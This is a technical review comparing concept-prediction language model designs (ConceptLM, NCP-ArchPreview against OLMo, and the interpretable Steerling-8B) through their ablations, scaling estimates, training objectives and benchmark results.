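Adding two ordinary layers to a model provides more than half of ConceptLM's gain on OpenWebText at 124 million parameters, but less than a tenth at 1.5 billion. At every size, ConceptLM's loss is 0.03 to 0.05 lower than that of the model with two extra layers, and ConceptLM adds less compute than those layers do.

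ContextLM, which has a concept module but no codebook or concept target, achieves most of this improvement too. On OpenWebText, ConceptLM's loss is lower than ContextLM's by 0.006 at the smallest model size and by about 0.014 at the other three. At 1.5 billion parameters, ContextLM has the better average perplexity (25.93 against 26.38), but only because of one version of LAMBADA. ConceptLM does better on the other three texts.

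The position of the module also matters. In the smallest GPT-2, Liu and colleagues got a perplexity of 21.19 on OpenWebText when they placed it after the first layer, almost the same as the 21.22 from two ordinary layers. Placing it before the first layer, where its concepts contain no context, gave the better result of 20.56 shown in the table.

The Pythia experiments used far more text, 300 billion tokens of the Pile. On held-out text from the Pile, ContextLM had slightly lower perplexity than ConceptLM at 70 million parameters (14.96 against 15.00) and at 410 million (8.67 against 8.70), while ConceptLM had lower perplexity at 160 million (10.93 against 11.14). On other texts, ConceptLM had lower average perplexity at all three sizes, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the codebook helps the model generalize. The plain Pythia models did worse than both, but the comparison includes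 no version with two ordinary layers added.

### What ConceptLM's extra losses contribute

Liu and colleagues tested the extra losses separately by removing one or both from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model while keeping its architecture fixed. They trained each version on 30 billion tokens. The paper labels the first column below "OpenWebText", but the values are consistent with those for the Pile, the text these models trained on.

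| Version | Training text | WikiText |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two more ordinary layers | 12.77 | 34.02 |
| Concept module, token loss only | 12.64 | 34.30 |
| With codebook loss | 12.62 | 33.66 |
| With concept loss | 13.21 | 35.95 |
| With both | 12.64 | 33.45 |

On the training text, the concept module lowers perplexity from 12.77 to 12.64, and the two extra losses together leave it unchanged. On WikiText, the losses lower perplexity by 2.5%. Average accuracy on nine tests, recalculated from the individual scores, rises from 39.4% to 40.3%, but the model with two ordinary layers scores 40.2%.

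The concept loss hurts performance without the codebook loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that the codebook then represents the hidden states poorly, so the module has to build its predictions from poor vectors. With both losses, the details of the codebook make little difference. Perplexity on the training text was 12.70 with 8 entries per segment, 12.64 with 64 and 12.68 with 256. Averaging over groups of 16 tokens gave 12.73, which is still slightly better than two ordinary layers and takes even less compute.

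Additional concept layers had a larger effect. Raising their number from two to ten lowered perplexity from 12.64 to 12.32, while adding ten ordinary layers instead gave only 12.73. This looks very favourable, since ten concept layers take about as much compute as two and a half ordinary ones, but the ordinary model improved by only 0.04 when it went from two to ten additional layers, which suggests the training settings did not suit a deep, narrow network. The published tables also contain at least one copying error, since the row for ten concept layers has the same nine test accuracies as the row for a different experiment, on where to insert the module.

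Some evidence suggests that the module helps with longer passages. ConceptLM's advantage over the model with two more ordinary layers grew as Liu and colleagues raised the training length from 512 to 2,048 tokens. They attribute this to the concept module's shorter sequence, which lets it relate distant groups more easily.

Liu and colleagues also converted an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B, by adding two concept layers and training it on another 9.6 billion tokens. It averaged 47.6 on four tests, 0.4 points more than a version with two extra ordinary layers. But Llama with no new layers scored 47.5 after the same additional training, so the 0.4-point gain mostly reflects how badly the ordinary layers worked when added to a finished model. Training took 71 hours with the concept layers and 80 with the ordinary ones, an 11% reduction, although FLOPs differed by only 4.7%. Liu and colleagues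 attribute the larger reduction in time to the concept layers moving less data through memory.

### NCP-ArchPreview against the released OLMo model

NCP-ArchPreview uses the design of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with an eight-layer concept module added in the middle of the 32 token layers. It was trained from scratch. After 5.73 trillion tokens, its loss was 0.091 lower than OLMo-3-7B's, and it had reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens. Because it uses 6% more compute per token, reaching that loss took about 55% of the compute. It therefore needed both fewer tokens and less compute, whereas the largest CoCoMix model needed fewer tokens but not less compute.

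Both models then went through mid-training, a second stage with 100 billion tokens of more selective data. The table gives average scores in percent after each stage.

| Tests | OLMo, pretraining | NCP-ArchPreview, pretraining | OLMo, mid-training | NCP-ArchPreview, mid-training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 54.50 | 56.73 | 58.32 | 59.94 |
| Mathematics | 20.79 | 24.54 | 55.63 | 57.39 |
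| Code | 25.15 | 27.79 | 39.42 | 38.77 |
| Science questions | 84.47 | 86.93 | 89.65 | 88.67 |
| Common sense | 70.08 | 74.71 | 76.85 | 77.76 |
| General questions | 54.29 | 54.76 | 53.49 | 54.04 |
| All 26 tests | 46.59 | 49.04 | 56.98 | 57.57 |

NCP-ArchPreview's lead over OLMo shrinks from 2.45 points after pretraining to 0.59 after mid-training, and the model falls slightly behind on code and science questions. It trails most on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where it scores 45.6% and OLMo scores 49.3%. The Intern-NCP Team point out that only about a tenth of the mid-training data is code, so a model can fit the whole mixture better and still do worse at programming.

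They also found that loss is a poor guide to test scores at this stage. Of the three mid-training recipes they tried, the ones that ended with lower training loss did worse on the tests. After mid-training, NCP-ArchPreview still matched OLMo's final loss with 66.2% of the tokens, but that is weak evidence about which model is more useful.

These comparisons are all between models of different sizes. NCP-ArchPreview has 40 layers and 8.94 billion parameters, while OLMo-3-7B has 32 layers and about 7 billion. The training recipes also differ. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the released 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. NCP-ArchPreview was trained with a learning rate of $6\times10^{-5}$ and, for most of its weights, Muon, a newer optimizer that can reach a given loss in fewer tokens than AdamW, the usual choice. If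 the released model used AdamW, some of the token saving comes from the optimizer.

One difference may have put NCP-ArchPreview at a disadvantage. To stay close to the original design, the Intern-NCP Team kept OLMo's attention normalization, which can make training unstable when used with Muon. Normalizing each attention head separately fixed the problem in smaller tests, but the team did not do this for the main model.

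### Separating parameters, module, connections and concept loss

NCP-ArchPreview also changes how information moves between layers. An ordinary transformer layer adds its output to the current hidden state. In NCP-ArchPreview, a small network at each layer instead forms the next state as a weighted sum of states from all the earlier layers in the same part of the model. Other connections carry states from the encoder to the concept module and the decoder, and from the concept module to the decoder. Such connections come from MUDDFormer, an earlier design for ordinary transformers, so a model that doesn't predict concepts could use them too.

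The gain over OLMo could therefore come from the added parameters, the concept module, the new connections or the concept loss. The Intern-NCP Team ran several controls, each of which keeps different things equal:

| Comparison | Layers, NCP-ArchPreview vs baseline | NCP-ArchPreview's compute per token | New connections in baseline | NCP-ArchPreview's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released OLMo, 5.73T tokens | 40 vs 32 | 6% more | no | 0.091 lower |
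| Equal compute, 200B tokens | 40 vs 34 | about equal | no | clearly lower |
| Equal size, 200B tokens | 40 vs 40 | 15% less | no | slightly higher |
| 3B models, 150B tokens | 19 vs 16 | about equal | yes | 0.0098 lower |

The 200-billion-token runs all use the same training recipe, so the optimizer can't explain the differences between them. They show that added parameters matter a lot. An ordinary 40-layer model with the same number of parameters as NCP-ArchPreview does slightly better, even though NCP-ArchPreview also has the new connections and the concept loss. For a developer limited mainly by memory, this test shows no improvement in loss from using NCP-ArchPreview.

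For a developer limited by compute, the 34-layer control is more relevant, and NCP-ArchPreview clearly beats it. The concept module makes this possible because its eight layers run on a quarter of the positions, so it adds the parameters of eight layers for the compute of two. This advantage requires only that some of the model's work can be done once every four tokens, whether or not the averages are concepts in any meaningful sense.

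A stepwise ablation over the same 200 billion tokens adds the concept module, then the new connections, then the concept loss to the 32-layer OLMo design. Each addition lowers the training loss. The report presents these results only as curves, so the precise size of each effect is unclear.

In separate experiments on a version of NCP-ArchPreview with about a billion parameters, the new connections lowered the loss by 0.0323 after 150 billion tokens, and 0.0273 of this came from the connections within each part. They added only 0.05% to the FLOPs, although that count leaves out storing and moving the earlier states.

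In the 3-billion-parameter comparison, the baseline has the same connections, so the remaining difference of 0.0098 reflects the combined effect of the concept module, its added parameters and the concept loss. Dividing 0.0323 by 0.0098 would be misleading, because the two results come from models of different sizes, and the first was measured at the end of training while the second is an average over the whole run. Even so, the new connections probably contribute more than everything related to concepts.

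The evidence is weakest for the concept loss itself. In ConceptLM it didn't improve perplexity on the training text, and in NCP-ArchPreview its effect is visible only as a gap between two curves. The loss might matter more in a longer run, since the ablation used 200 billion tokens, less than 4% of the full training data, and NCP-ArchPreview's lead over OLMo kept growing throughout pretraining. Testing this would require training the complete architecture without the concept loss for trillions of tokens.

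### The scaling estimate

The Intern-NCP Team also compared the two designs at several fixed compute budgets. For each design and budget, they tried different combinations of model size and training length, tuned the learning rate, and kept the lowest validation loss. They then fitted a curve to each design's lowest losses. The curves imply that NCP-ArchPreview is 1.74 times as efficient as OLMo, so it needs about 57% of the compute to reach the same loss.

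This method is fairer than a comparison with one released model because each design can use the size that suits it best. But it measures the combined effect of all the design changes, including the new connections. The report lists the settings for every NCP-ArchPreview run but not for the OLMo runs, so readers can't check whether both designs used the same optimizer.

The figure also seems large compared with the controls. NCP-ArchPreview's best loss fell from 2.759 to 2.449 as the budget grew from $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs. At that rate, using 1.74 times the compute would lower the loss by about 0.07, seven times the difference in the 3-billion-parameter comparison. The new connections would explain part of this gap, and the runs' smaller scale may explain some of the rest.

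The main training run used roughly $2.5\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, estimated from the layer sizes, which is about 2,500 times the largest budget in the scaling experiments. The best small models in those experiments also trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than the main run did. The 1.74 figure is therefore an estimate for small, efficiently sized models, and applying it to a model like NCP-ArchPreview requires a long extrapolation.

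### Comparison with multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction is a natural method to compare with ConceptLM, since it also trains a model to predict more than the next token. In a small test in the ConceptLM paper, a model trained to predict four tokens had a perplexity of 14.83 on the training text, far worse than ConceptLM's 12.64. This is weak evidence about how the methods compare at larger scales, because the test model has 160 million parameters and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, multi-token prediction tends not to help models with fewer than 3 billion.

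The 3-billion-parameter experiment is a better test. The Intern-NCP Team trained OLMo and NCP-ArchPreview, each with and without multi-token prediction. They used the variant from DeepSeek-V3, in which an extra layer predicts the token two positions ahead, and weighted that layer's loss by 0.3. All four models have the new connections. The losses below are for the next token only, averaged over 150 billion training tokens.

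| Model | Average loss | Change | Training FLOPs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo | 2.3805 | | |
| OLMo with multi-token prediction | 2.3739 | −0.0065 | +15.6% |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 2.3707 | −0.0098 | −0.6% |
| NCP-ArchPreview with multi-token prediction | 2.3664 | −0.0141 | +15.0% |

NCP-ArchPreview has a larger effect than multi-token prediction and takes no additional compute. The averages may understate its lead, because they include the early part of the run, before NCP-ArchPreview overtook the model with multi-token prediction. However, NCP-ArchPreview's main network has three more layers than OLMo's. Developers can remove the layer for multi-token prediction after training, but not the concept module.

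The gains from the two methods mostly add up. Together, the methods lower the loss by 0.0141, compared with 0.0163 if their effects were fully independent, so the model seems to learn partly different things from each. Developers also often value multi-token prediction because its extra predictions speed up generation, a benefit that next-token loss doesn't measure.

Concept vectors can also help speed up generation. The Intern-NCP Team gave one to a 1.1-billion-parameter drafter, a smaller model that proposes several tokens for the main model to check. The vector came from the last complete group of four tokens. The average number of tokens per check rose from 5.93 to 6.18, or 4.2%, with only 40,000 additional parameters. The gain was largest on HumanEval, at 7.6%. The formula for this experiment uses the average of the encoder's states, not the concept module's prediction, so an ordinary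 model's middle layers might provide an equally useful vector.

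## Routing every prediction through labelled concepts

The codebook entries in ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview have no names, so a person can't tell from them what the model is about to write. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose and name the concepts first, and the model has to base its prediction on them. Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020 for classification. A bird classifier of this kind might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then name the species from those estimates alone. A user can correct a wrong estimate and get a new answer.

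Generating text or images this way is harder, because they contain far more than any list of concepts covers. In 2024, Aya Ismail and other researchers extended the design to generative models and added an unlabelled channel for whatever the concepts leave out. Ismail co-founded Guide Labs, which applied the idea to language models. The company announced an 8-billion-parameter model in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) and released its weights and code. The results below are the company's own, mostly from the technical report that Madsen and colleagues published in June.

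### How Atlas builds the list of concepts

Before training, Guide Labs needed a list of concepts, and labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. It built a system called Atlas to produce both.

Atlas first divides a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks. Each chunk is a run of whole sentences about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. The tags describe purpose and tone as well as subject. For example, the tags for a passage about a Pokémon game include "gaming", "random-generation", "how-to" and "neutral". This produces about 14 million different tags, many of which mean the same thing.

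A second model turns each tag into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 80,000 groups, which should put similar tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" together. Mistral rates how coherent each group is, and Atlas discards about 17,000 of them. In an example from the technical report, a discarded group contains "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which are spelled similarly but share no meaning. Mistral writes a label and a one-sentence description for each remaining group, and Atlas then merges near-duplicates in three rounds. That leaves about 33,600 concepts, and another 126 from fixed lists, mostly of tones, bring the total to 33,732.

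Finally, Atlas trains a much smaller model, with about 0.6 billion parameters, to predict which of these concepts occur in a chunk. Guide Labs ran this annotator on all 11 billion chunks of the training text. Judging by the annotator's size, this took very roughly 2% as much compute as training Steerling-8B. The annotator makes mistakes, and its labels apply to whole chunks, not to particular words.

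### Three channels for one hidden state

Steerling-8B has an ordinary stack of 32 transformer layers, which produces a hidden state $h$ with 4,096 entries at each position. Normally $h$ would go directly to the output layer. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, in which two small networks take $h$ as input. The first gives each of the 33,732 labelled concepts an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second does the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and which the model develops during training. Each concept also has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the module multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up:

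$$\hat{k}=\sum_i k_iK_i, \qquad \hat{u}=\sum_j u_jU_j, \qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat{k}-\hat{u}, \qquad \bar{h}=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

The known channel is $\hat{k}$, the unknown channel is $\hat{u}$, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever neither captures. The output layer receives their sum, $\bar{h}$.

Storing a separate vector for every unknown concept would take about 415 million parameters. Steerling-8B instead builds these vectors from 256 shared directions, which cuts the number to 27 million but confines the unknown channel to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. In its final form, the model keeps only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each position, so at most 160 concepts contribute to any one prediction.

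### A logit as a sum of contributions

The output layer is linear, so the logit of a token $y$ splits into one term for each concept and one for the residual:

$$\ell_y=\bar{h}^\top W_y=\sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y+\sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y$$

Take the text "The central bank raised interest" again, with invented numbers and only two possible next tokens, "rates" and "groups". Their output vectors are (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 2), and the hidden state is (2.0, 1.5). Three concepts are active:

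| Part | Activation | Concept vector | Share of hidden state | Adds to "rates" | Adds to "groups" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monetary policy (known) | 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 3.60 | 2.70 |
| Hobbies (known) | 0.1 | (−1, 2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Unlabelled concept | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Residual | | | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | (2.0, 1.5) | 4.50 | 4.00 |

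The difference of 0.5 between the logits gives "rates" a probability of 62%, mainly because of the monetary policy concept. Without that concept's contribution, the logits would be 0.9 and 1.3, and the probability of "rates" would drop to 40%.

The unlabelled concept adds 0.60 to the logit of "rates" but 0.70 to the logit of "groups", so removing it would raise the probability of "rates" to 65%. Steerling-8B ranks concepts by how much they add to the logit of the token it produced. A concept can therefore rank high even if it made that token slightly less likely.

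The sum is exact but covers only the last step of the computation. It doesn't explain how the 32 layers below produced an activation of 0.9 for monetary policy, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim it does.

### What the residual lets through

The residual is the hidden state minus the other two channels, so the three add up to the original hidden state. Unless someone edits a concept, $\bar{h}$ equals $h$, and the finished model gives the same probabilities as if $h$ went directly to the output layer. The module splits the hidden state into parts without restricting what gets through, so it is a much looser bottleneck than the bird classifier's. To discourage the model from relying on the residual, training randomly drops part of it, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in the later stage.

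*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter version of the design, in which the output layer receives only $\hat{k}+\hat{u}$ and anything the concepts miss is lost. The paper reports that models with this module learned almost as well as ordinary ones.

The technical report contains a less favourable result. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its loss was higher throughout training than that of the version with a residual. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the right ending for a passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing scores 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's gain over chance.

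The conflict may arise because the 1.5-billion-parameter model builds its unknown concepts from 256 shared directions, while its hidden states have 2,304 dimensions. Without a residual, the known concepts have to supply everything outside those 256 directions. The earlier post doesn't mention this restriction, and a model with a separate vector for each unknown concept might lose much less. But Steerling-8B also has the restriction, and it keeps the residual because removing it hurt performance too much. Its capability figures therefore don't measure the loss from a strict bottleneck.

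### Filling in masked tokens

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in missing tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Large Concept Models also use diffusion, but they remove noise from a vector, whereas the noise in Steerling-8B is a special marker that hides a token. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Each token can draw on all the tokens in its own block and in earlier blocks, but not on later blocks. The model can therefore store and reuse its computations for finished blocks, as ordinary language models do for earlier tokens.

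Guide Labs chose this design partly because many concepts take several words to express, and a model that works on a whole block has more choice about where to put them. The marker also helps explain outputs. The model has learned to treat it as missing information, so one can estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing that word with the marker.

The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion. Madsen and colleagues also trained it as part of autoregressive models, which predict tokens from left to right.

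### The training objective

The token loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{M}$ of hidden positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\log p_\theta(x^i\mid\text{visible tokens})$$

In the autoregressive versions, the ordinary next-token loss takes its place. Training adds three more terms, each with a weight $\lambda$ of 1 during pretraining:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_{\text{concept}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_{\text{indep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

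**Concept loss.** Atlas labels chunks, but the model computes activations for single tokens. To connect the two, training calculates the probability that concept $c$ occurs at least once in the chunk, and compares it with the label $y_c$, which is 1 or 0:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_{t\in\text{chunk}}(1-k_{c,t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}=-\sum_c\big[y_c\log k_c^{\text{chunk}}+(1-y_c)\log(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}})\big]$$

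If a three-token chunk has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for a concept, the chunk's probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.93, and the loss is only 0.07 when the concept is present. One high activation is enough for a low loss, so an autoregressive model can leave the concept inactive until the topic is obvious. Steerling-8B's concept loss has more to do with recognizing what a passage is about, whereas CoCoMix's labels depend on the next token and force the model to look ahead.

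The loss is much stricter about absent concepts. An activation of 0.01 at each of 150 tokens gives a 78% probability that the concept occurs somewhere, so activations for absent concepts have to be very close to zero almost everywhere. Guide Labs treats a missing label as unknown when it trains the annotator, but in the formula for Steerling-8B's loss, a missing label counts as absence. If the annotator misses a concept, the model could therefore learn to suppress it even though it is present.

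**Reconstruction loss.** The unknown channel learns to capture what the labelled concepts leave out. Its target is the hidden state minus the vectors of all the concepts that the chunk's labels mark as present:

$$\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}=\sum_i k_i^{\text{GT}}K_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert\hat{u}_t-(h_t-\hat{k}^{\text{GT}})\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose monetary policy is the only labelled concept in the example's chunk. Then $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$ is (2, 1) and the target for the unknown channel is (0, 0.5). The channel's actual value is (0.2, 0.3), so the squared error is 0.08. Because the labels apply to whole chunks, $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$ is the same at every position in a chunk. The unknown channel's target therefore includes everything in the hidden states that distinguishes one word from the next.

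**Independence loss.** The last term discourages the unknown channel from repeating what the known channel already contains. It takes a batch of $B$ tokens, subtracts the average from each channel's vectors, and penalizes every correlation between an entry of one and an entry of the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(B-1)}\lVert\Psi^\top\Phi\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the centred known and unknown vectors, and $d$ is their length. The penalty detects only linear relationships, so the known and unknown vectors can still share information in nonlinear ways. Like the reconstruction loss, it updates only the unknown side.

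After pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B went through mid-training on another 150 billion. This stage also penalized overlap between the residual and the known channel. Four short phases within it used two losses of their own to train the model to respond when someone edits a concept.

### Training with the true concepts

Early in training, the predicted activations are close to useless, so concept teacher forcing sometimes gives the output layer the true concepts, $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$, in place of $\hat{k}$. In the example, this swaps (1.7, 1.1) for (2, 1). The probability of a swap starts at 1, falls to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining, and drops to zero during mid-training. The unknown channel has no labels, so training sometimes replaces it with its target, $h-\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$, on a similar schedule.

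Teacher forcing also guards against leakage. When the output layer receives predicted activations, the token loss can push them to carry useful information unrelated to their labels. True labels can't carry this extra information. Koh and colleagues always train the final predictor on true labels, but a language model trained this way would never learn to handle its own mistakes. Using the model's own predictions too early also causes problems. In a small-scale test, reducing the probability of teacher forcing to zero during pretraining left capability unchanged, but the concepts' vectors matched their labels much less closely.

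Feeding true labels into Steerling-8B during training can leak information about the words it has to fill in. Atlas labels each chunk from its full text, including those hidden words, so if the label "monetary policy" reaches the output layer, it makes a hidden "rates" easier to predict. The mid-training schedule should correct any dependence on this leak, because by the end the model has only its own concept predictions. CoCoMix avoids the problem by never feeding true labels into the model.

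The effect of the swap also depends on whether training recalculates the residual afterwards. If it does, the three parts again add up to $h$, and the true concepts matter only where dropout has removed some of the residual. If it keeps the old residual, the output layer receives a different vector every time. The published formulas are compatible with either procedure.

### What the smaller models show about cost

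The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and, by the technical report's FLOPs formula, adds around 3.5% to the computation per token. NCP-ArchPreview adds 6%, and CoCoMix adds two-thirds at its largest size. How much loss the module adds at equal compute matters more, because a module that adds little computation can still make the model worse.

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the module. At each of four compute budgets, they tried several model sizes and estimated the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law, in which the lowest loss is proportional to compute raised to a negative exponent, and separately estimated the limit that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data.

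| Models | Compute budgets (FLOPs) | Exponent | Estimated floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autoregressive | $6\times10^{18}$ to $1\times10^{20}$ | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | $1\times10^{19}$ to $3.1\times10^{20}$ | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | $6\times10^{18}$ to $1\times10^{20}$ | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | $1\times10^{19}$ to $3.1\times10^{20}$ | −0.072 | 1.94 |

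They conclude that the module causes a "small, fixed" offset in scaling, and that the penalty doesn't grow with compute. They show the size of the offset in loss only as a gap between curves, but the exponents they report imply that the gap narrows with compute rather than staying fixed. Ten times the compute lowers the autoregressive loss by 13% without the module and 15% with it, and the diffusion loss by 11% without it and 15% with it.

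The estimated floors imply, implausibly, that the models with concepts would eventually reach a loss about 0.7 nats lower than the models without them. Madsen and colleagues give a more plausible reason for the steeper curves. The list of concepts has the same length at every model size, so the concept module makes up 89% of all parameters in the smallest model, which has a 9-million-parameter backbone. This share shrinks as the backbone grows, so the small runs may exaggerate how much the concepts raise the loss at 8 billion parameters, but we can't determine the actual increase from them.

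The listed compute budgets also span only a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for those with concepts, although the report describes the runs as covering three orders of magnitude. The two ranges overlap over only a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used $7.6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, 760 times as many as the largest ordinary model in the comparison.

A curve fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. A plain power law, with no floor, predicted 2.25. The fitted curve is so flat at this scale that the 0.11 difference corresponds to roughly a factor of three in compute, by an estimate from the fitted values. A perfect prediction would show that models with the module follow their own trend, but it still wouldn't show how they compare with models that lack it.

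The 2.72 also isn't comparable to the losses of ordinary language models, because it comes from filling in hidden tokens, and Madsen and colleagues found that different ways of averaging over the amount of masking changed the same model's loss by up to one nat.

### Comparison with other models of similar size

The second test of whether this routing lowers performance is a comparison with six open models from other developers. The table gives scores in percent. The general column is the average of HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, recalculated from the individual results.

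| Model | Training compute | General tests | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH | All seven |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 61.8 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 64.0 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 64.3 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 66.1 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 76.9 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 70.4 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 60.4 |
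| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 71.1 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 60.0 |

The peers average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 points behind, or about 11%. This matches Guide Labs' claim that the model scores within roughly 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It also scores higher overall than LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, which Guide Labs presents as a sign that interpretability hasn't reduced capability.

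That lead comes entirely from GSM8K. On the general tests, Steerling-8B is 2 to 2.5 points behind both models. Its GSM8K score was only 14.0% after pretraining, much like theirs, and rose to 44.4% after mid-training that included 16 billion tokens of mathematics. In a trial run, just 10 billion tokens of mid-training, half of them mathematics, had already raised it to 44.1%. The lead over LLaMA 2 therefore reflects the training data far more than the concept module.

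Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses also have other causes. During pretraining, the share of hidden tokens gradually rose to about 80%, which left the model with little context. Madsen and colleagues blame this for the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, falling by about a quarter from its peak by the end of pretraining. Hiding fewer tokens and using better data in mid-training raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%. They also acknowledge that only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code. An ordinary diffusion model trained with the same schedule and data might have had the same problems.

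LLaDA is the closest match because it too learns to fill in hidden tokens. It used about twice the compute and scores 10 points higher. But LLaDA learned from different text, and its tokens can draw on the whole sequence, so the 10-point gap doesn't measure how much the concept module lowers the score either. The peers' scores come from their developers' reports, which may have used different test settings.

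Measuring the module's penalty directly would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data, masking schedule and mid-training but without the module, which the technical report doesn't include. The best evidence is still the paired small runs, which differ mainly in whether the module is present. Based on those runs, a large and growing penalty looks unlikely for a module that keeps its residual.

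### Adding concepts after pretraining

Guide Labs labels the whole training corpus and trains from scratch because it expects constraints to work best while the model's representations are still forming. Its scaling runs can't test this because none of them adds the concept module to an already trained model.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, adds concepts to an existing language model, which takes less compute than training a model with them from the start. For classification, ChatGPT proposes concepts that might distinguish the classes, and a sentence-embedding model scores how well each training text fits each concept. A new layer learns to reproduce those scores, and a sparse linear layer then picks the class. The concept sets are small and specific to a task. Madsen and colleagues point out that, for a collection of news articles, they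 cover categories such as world, sport, business and technology.

The version that generates text is closer to Steerling-8B. It has a layer of labelled concepts and a parallel layer without labels, and both are used to predict the next token. It separates the two layers through adversarial training rather than by penalizing correlations. A small classifier is trained to identify the concept from the unlabelled layer, and that layer is trained to make the classifier fail. This can remove nonlinear overlap that Steerling-8B's independence loss would miss, though only the kinds the classifier can detect. Training such a classifier is manageable for a handful of concepts but would be much harder for 33,732.

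Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also have an additive structure but no list of concepts. They learn several "sense" vectors for each word from the beginning of training and predict the next word from a weighted sum of the senses in the text so far. A person has to work out afterwards what each sense means, as with SAE features. Training needs no annotation, but a developer who wants a control for a particular topic may find that no sense matches it.

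## Reading predicted concepts: what they show and how accurate the labels are

A developer can print the concepts that Steerling-8B, CoCoMix, ConceptLM or NCP-ArchPreview predicts as it runs, but how much a reader can learn from the output varies greatly, and even readable output can be wrong. Steerling-8B's labelled concepts have written labels before training begins. CoCoMix's descriptions have to come from another model's sparse autoencoder (SAE), and ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview come with no descriptions of their codebook entries.

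### The same position in three designs

Suppose a text begins "Because of the storm, the ferry was" and continues "cancelled until Monday morning". If each word and the comma is one token, the opening has eight tokens. The table shows made-up outputs at the last one, "was", where each model predicts "cancelled".

| Design | Example output |
|---|---|
| CoCoMix | Feature 8112: 7.4; feature 30551: 6.9; feature 1904: 5.2; 29 more features |
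| NCP-ArchPreview | Codebook 1: entry 17 (0.46), entry 90 (0.21), 126 more; codebook 2: entry 5 (0.38), 127 more; 30 more codebooks |
| Steerling-8B | Severe weather disruption: +1.9; passenger shipping: +1.2; unlabelled concept 40233: +0.8; residual: +0.6; further concepts |

The CoCoMix numbers are logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. These are easy to misread because the four labels at each position share a total probability of 1. If $P(i \in \mathcal{I})$ is the chance that feature $i$ is one of the four labels, the concept loss is lowest when

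$$q_i = \frac{P(i \in \mathcal{I})}{4}$$

A softmax probability of 0.2 therefore corresponds to an 80% chance, provided the token loss hasn't distorted the logits. Even then, a high value means that the feature is likely to matter for GPT-2's next-token prediction, not that the passage is about that feature.

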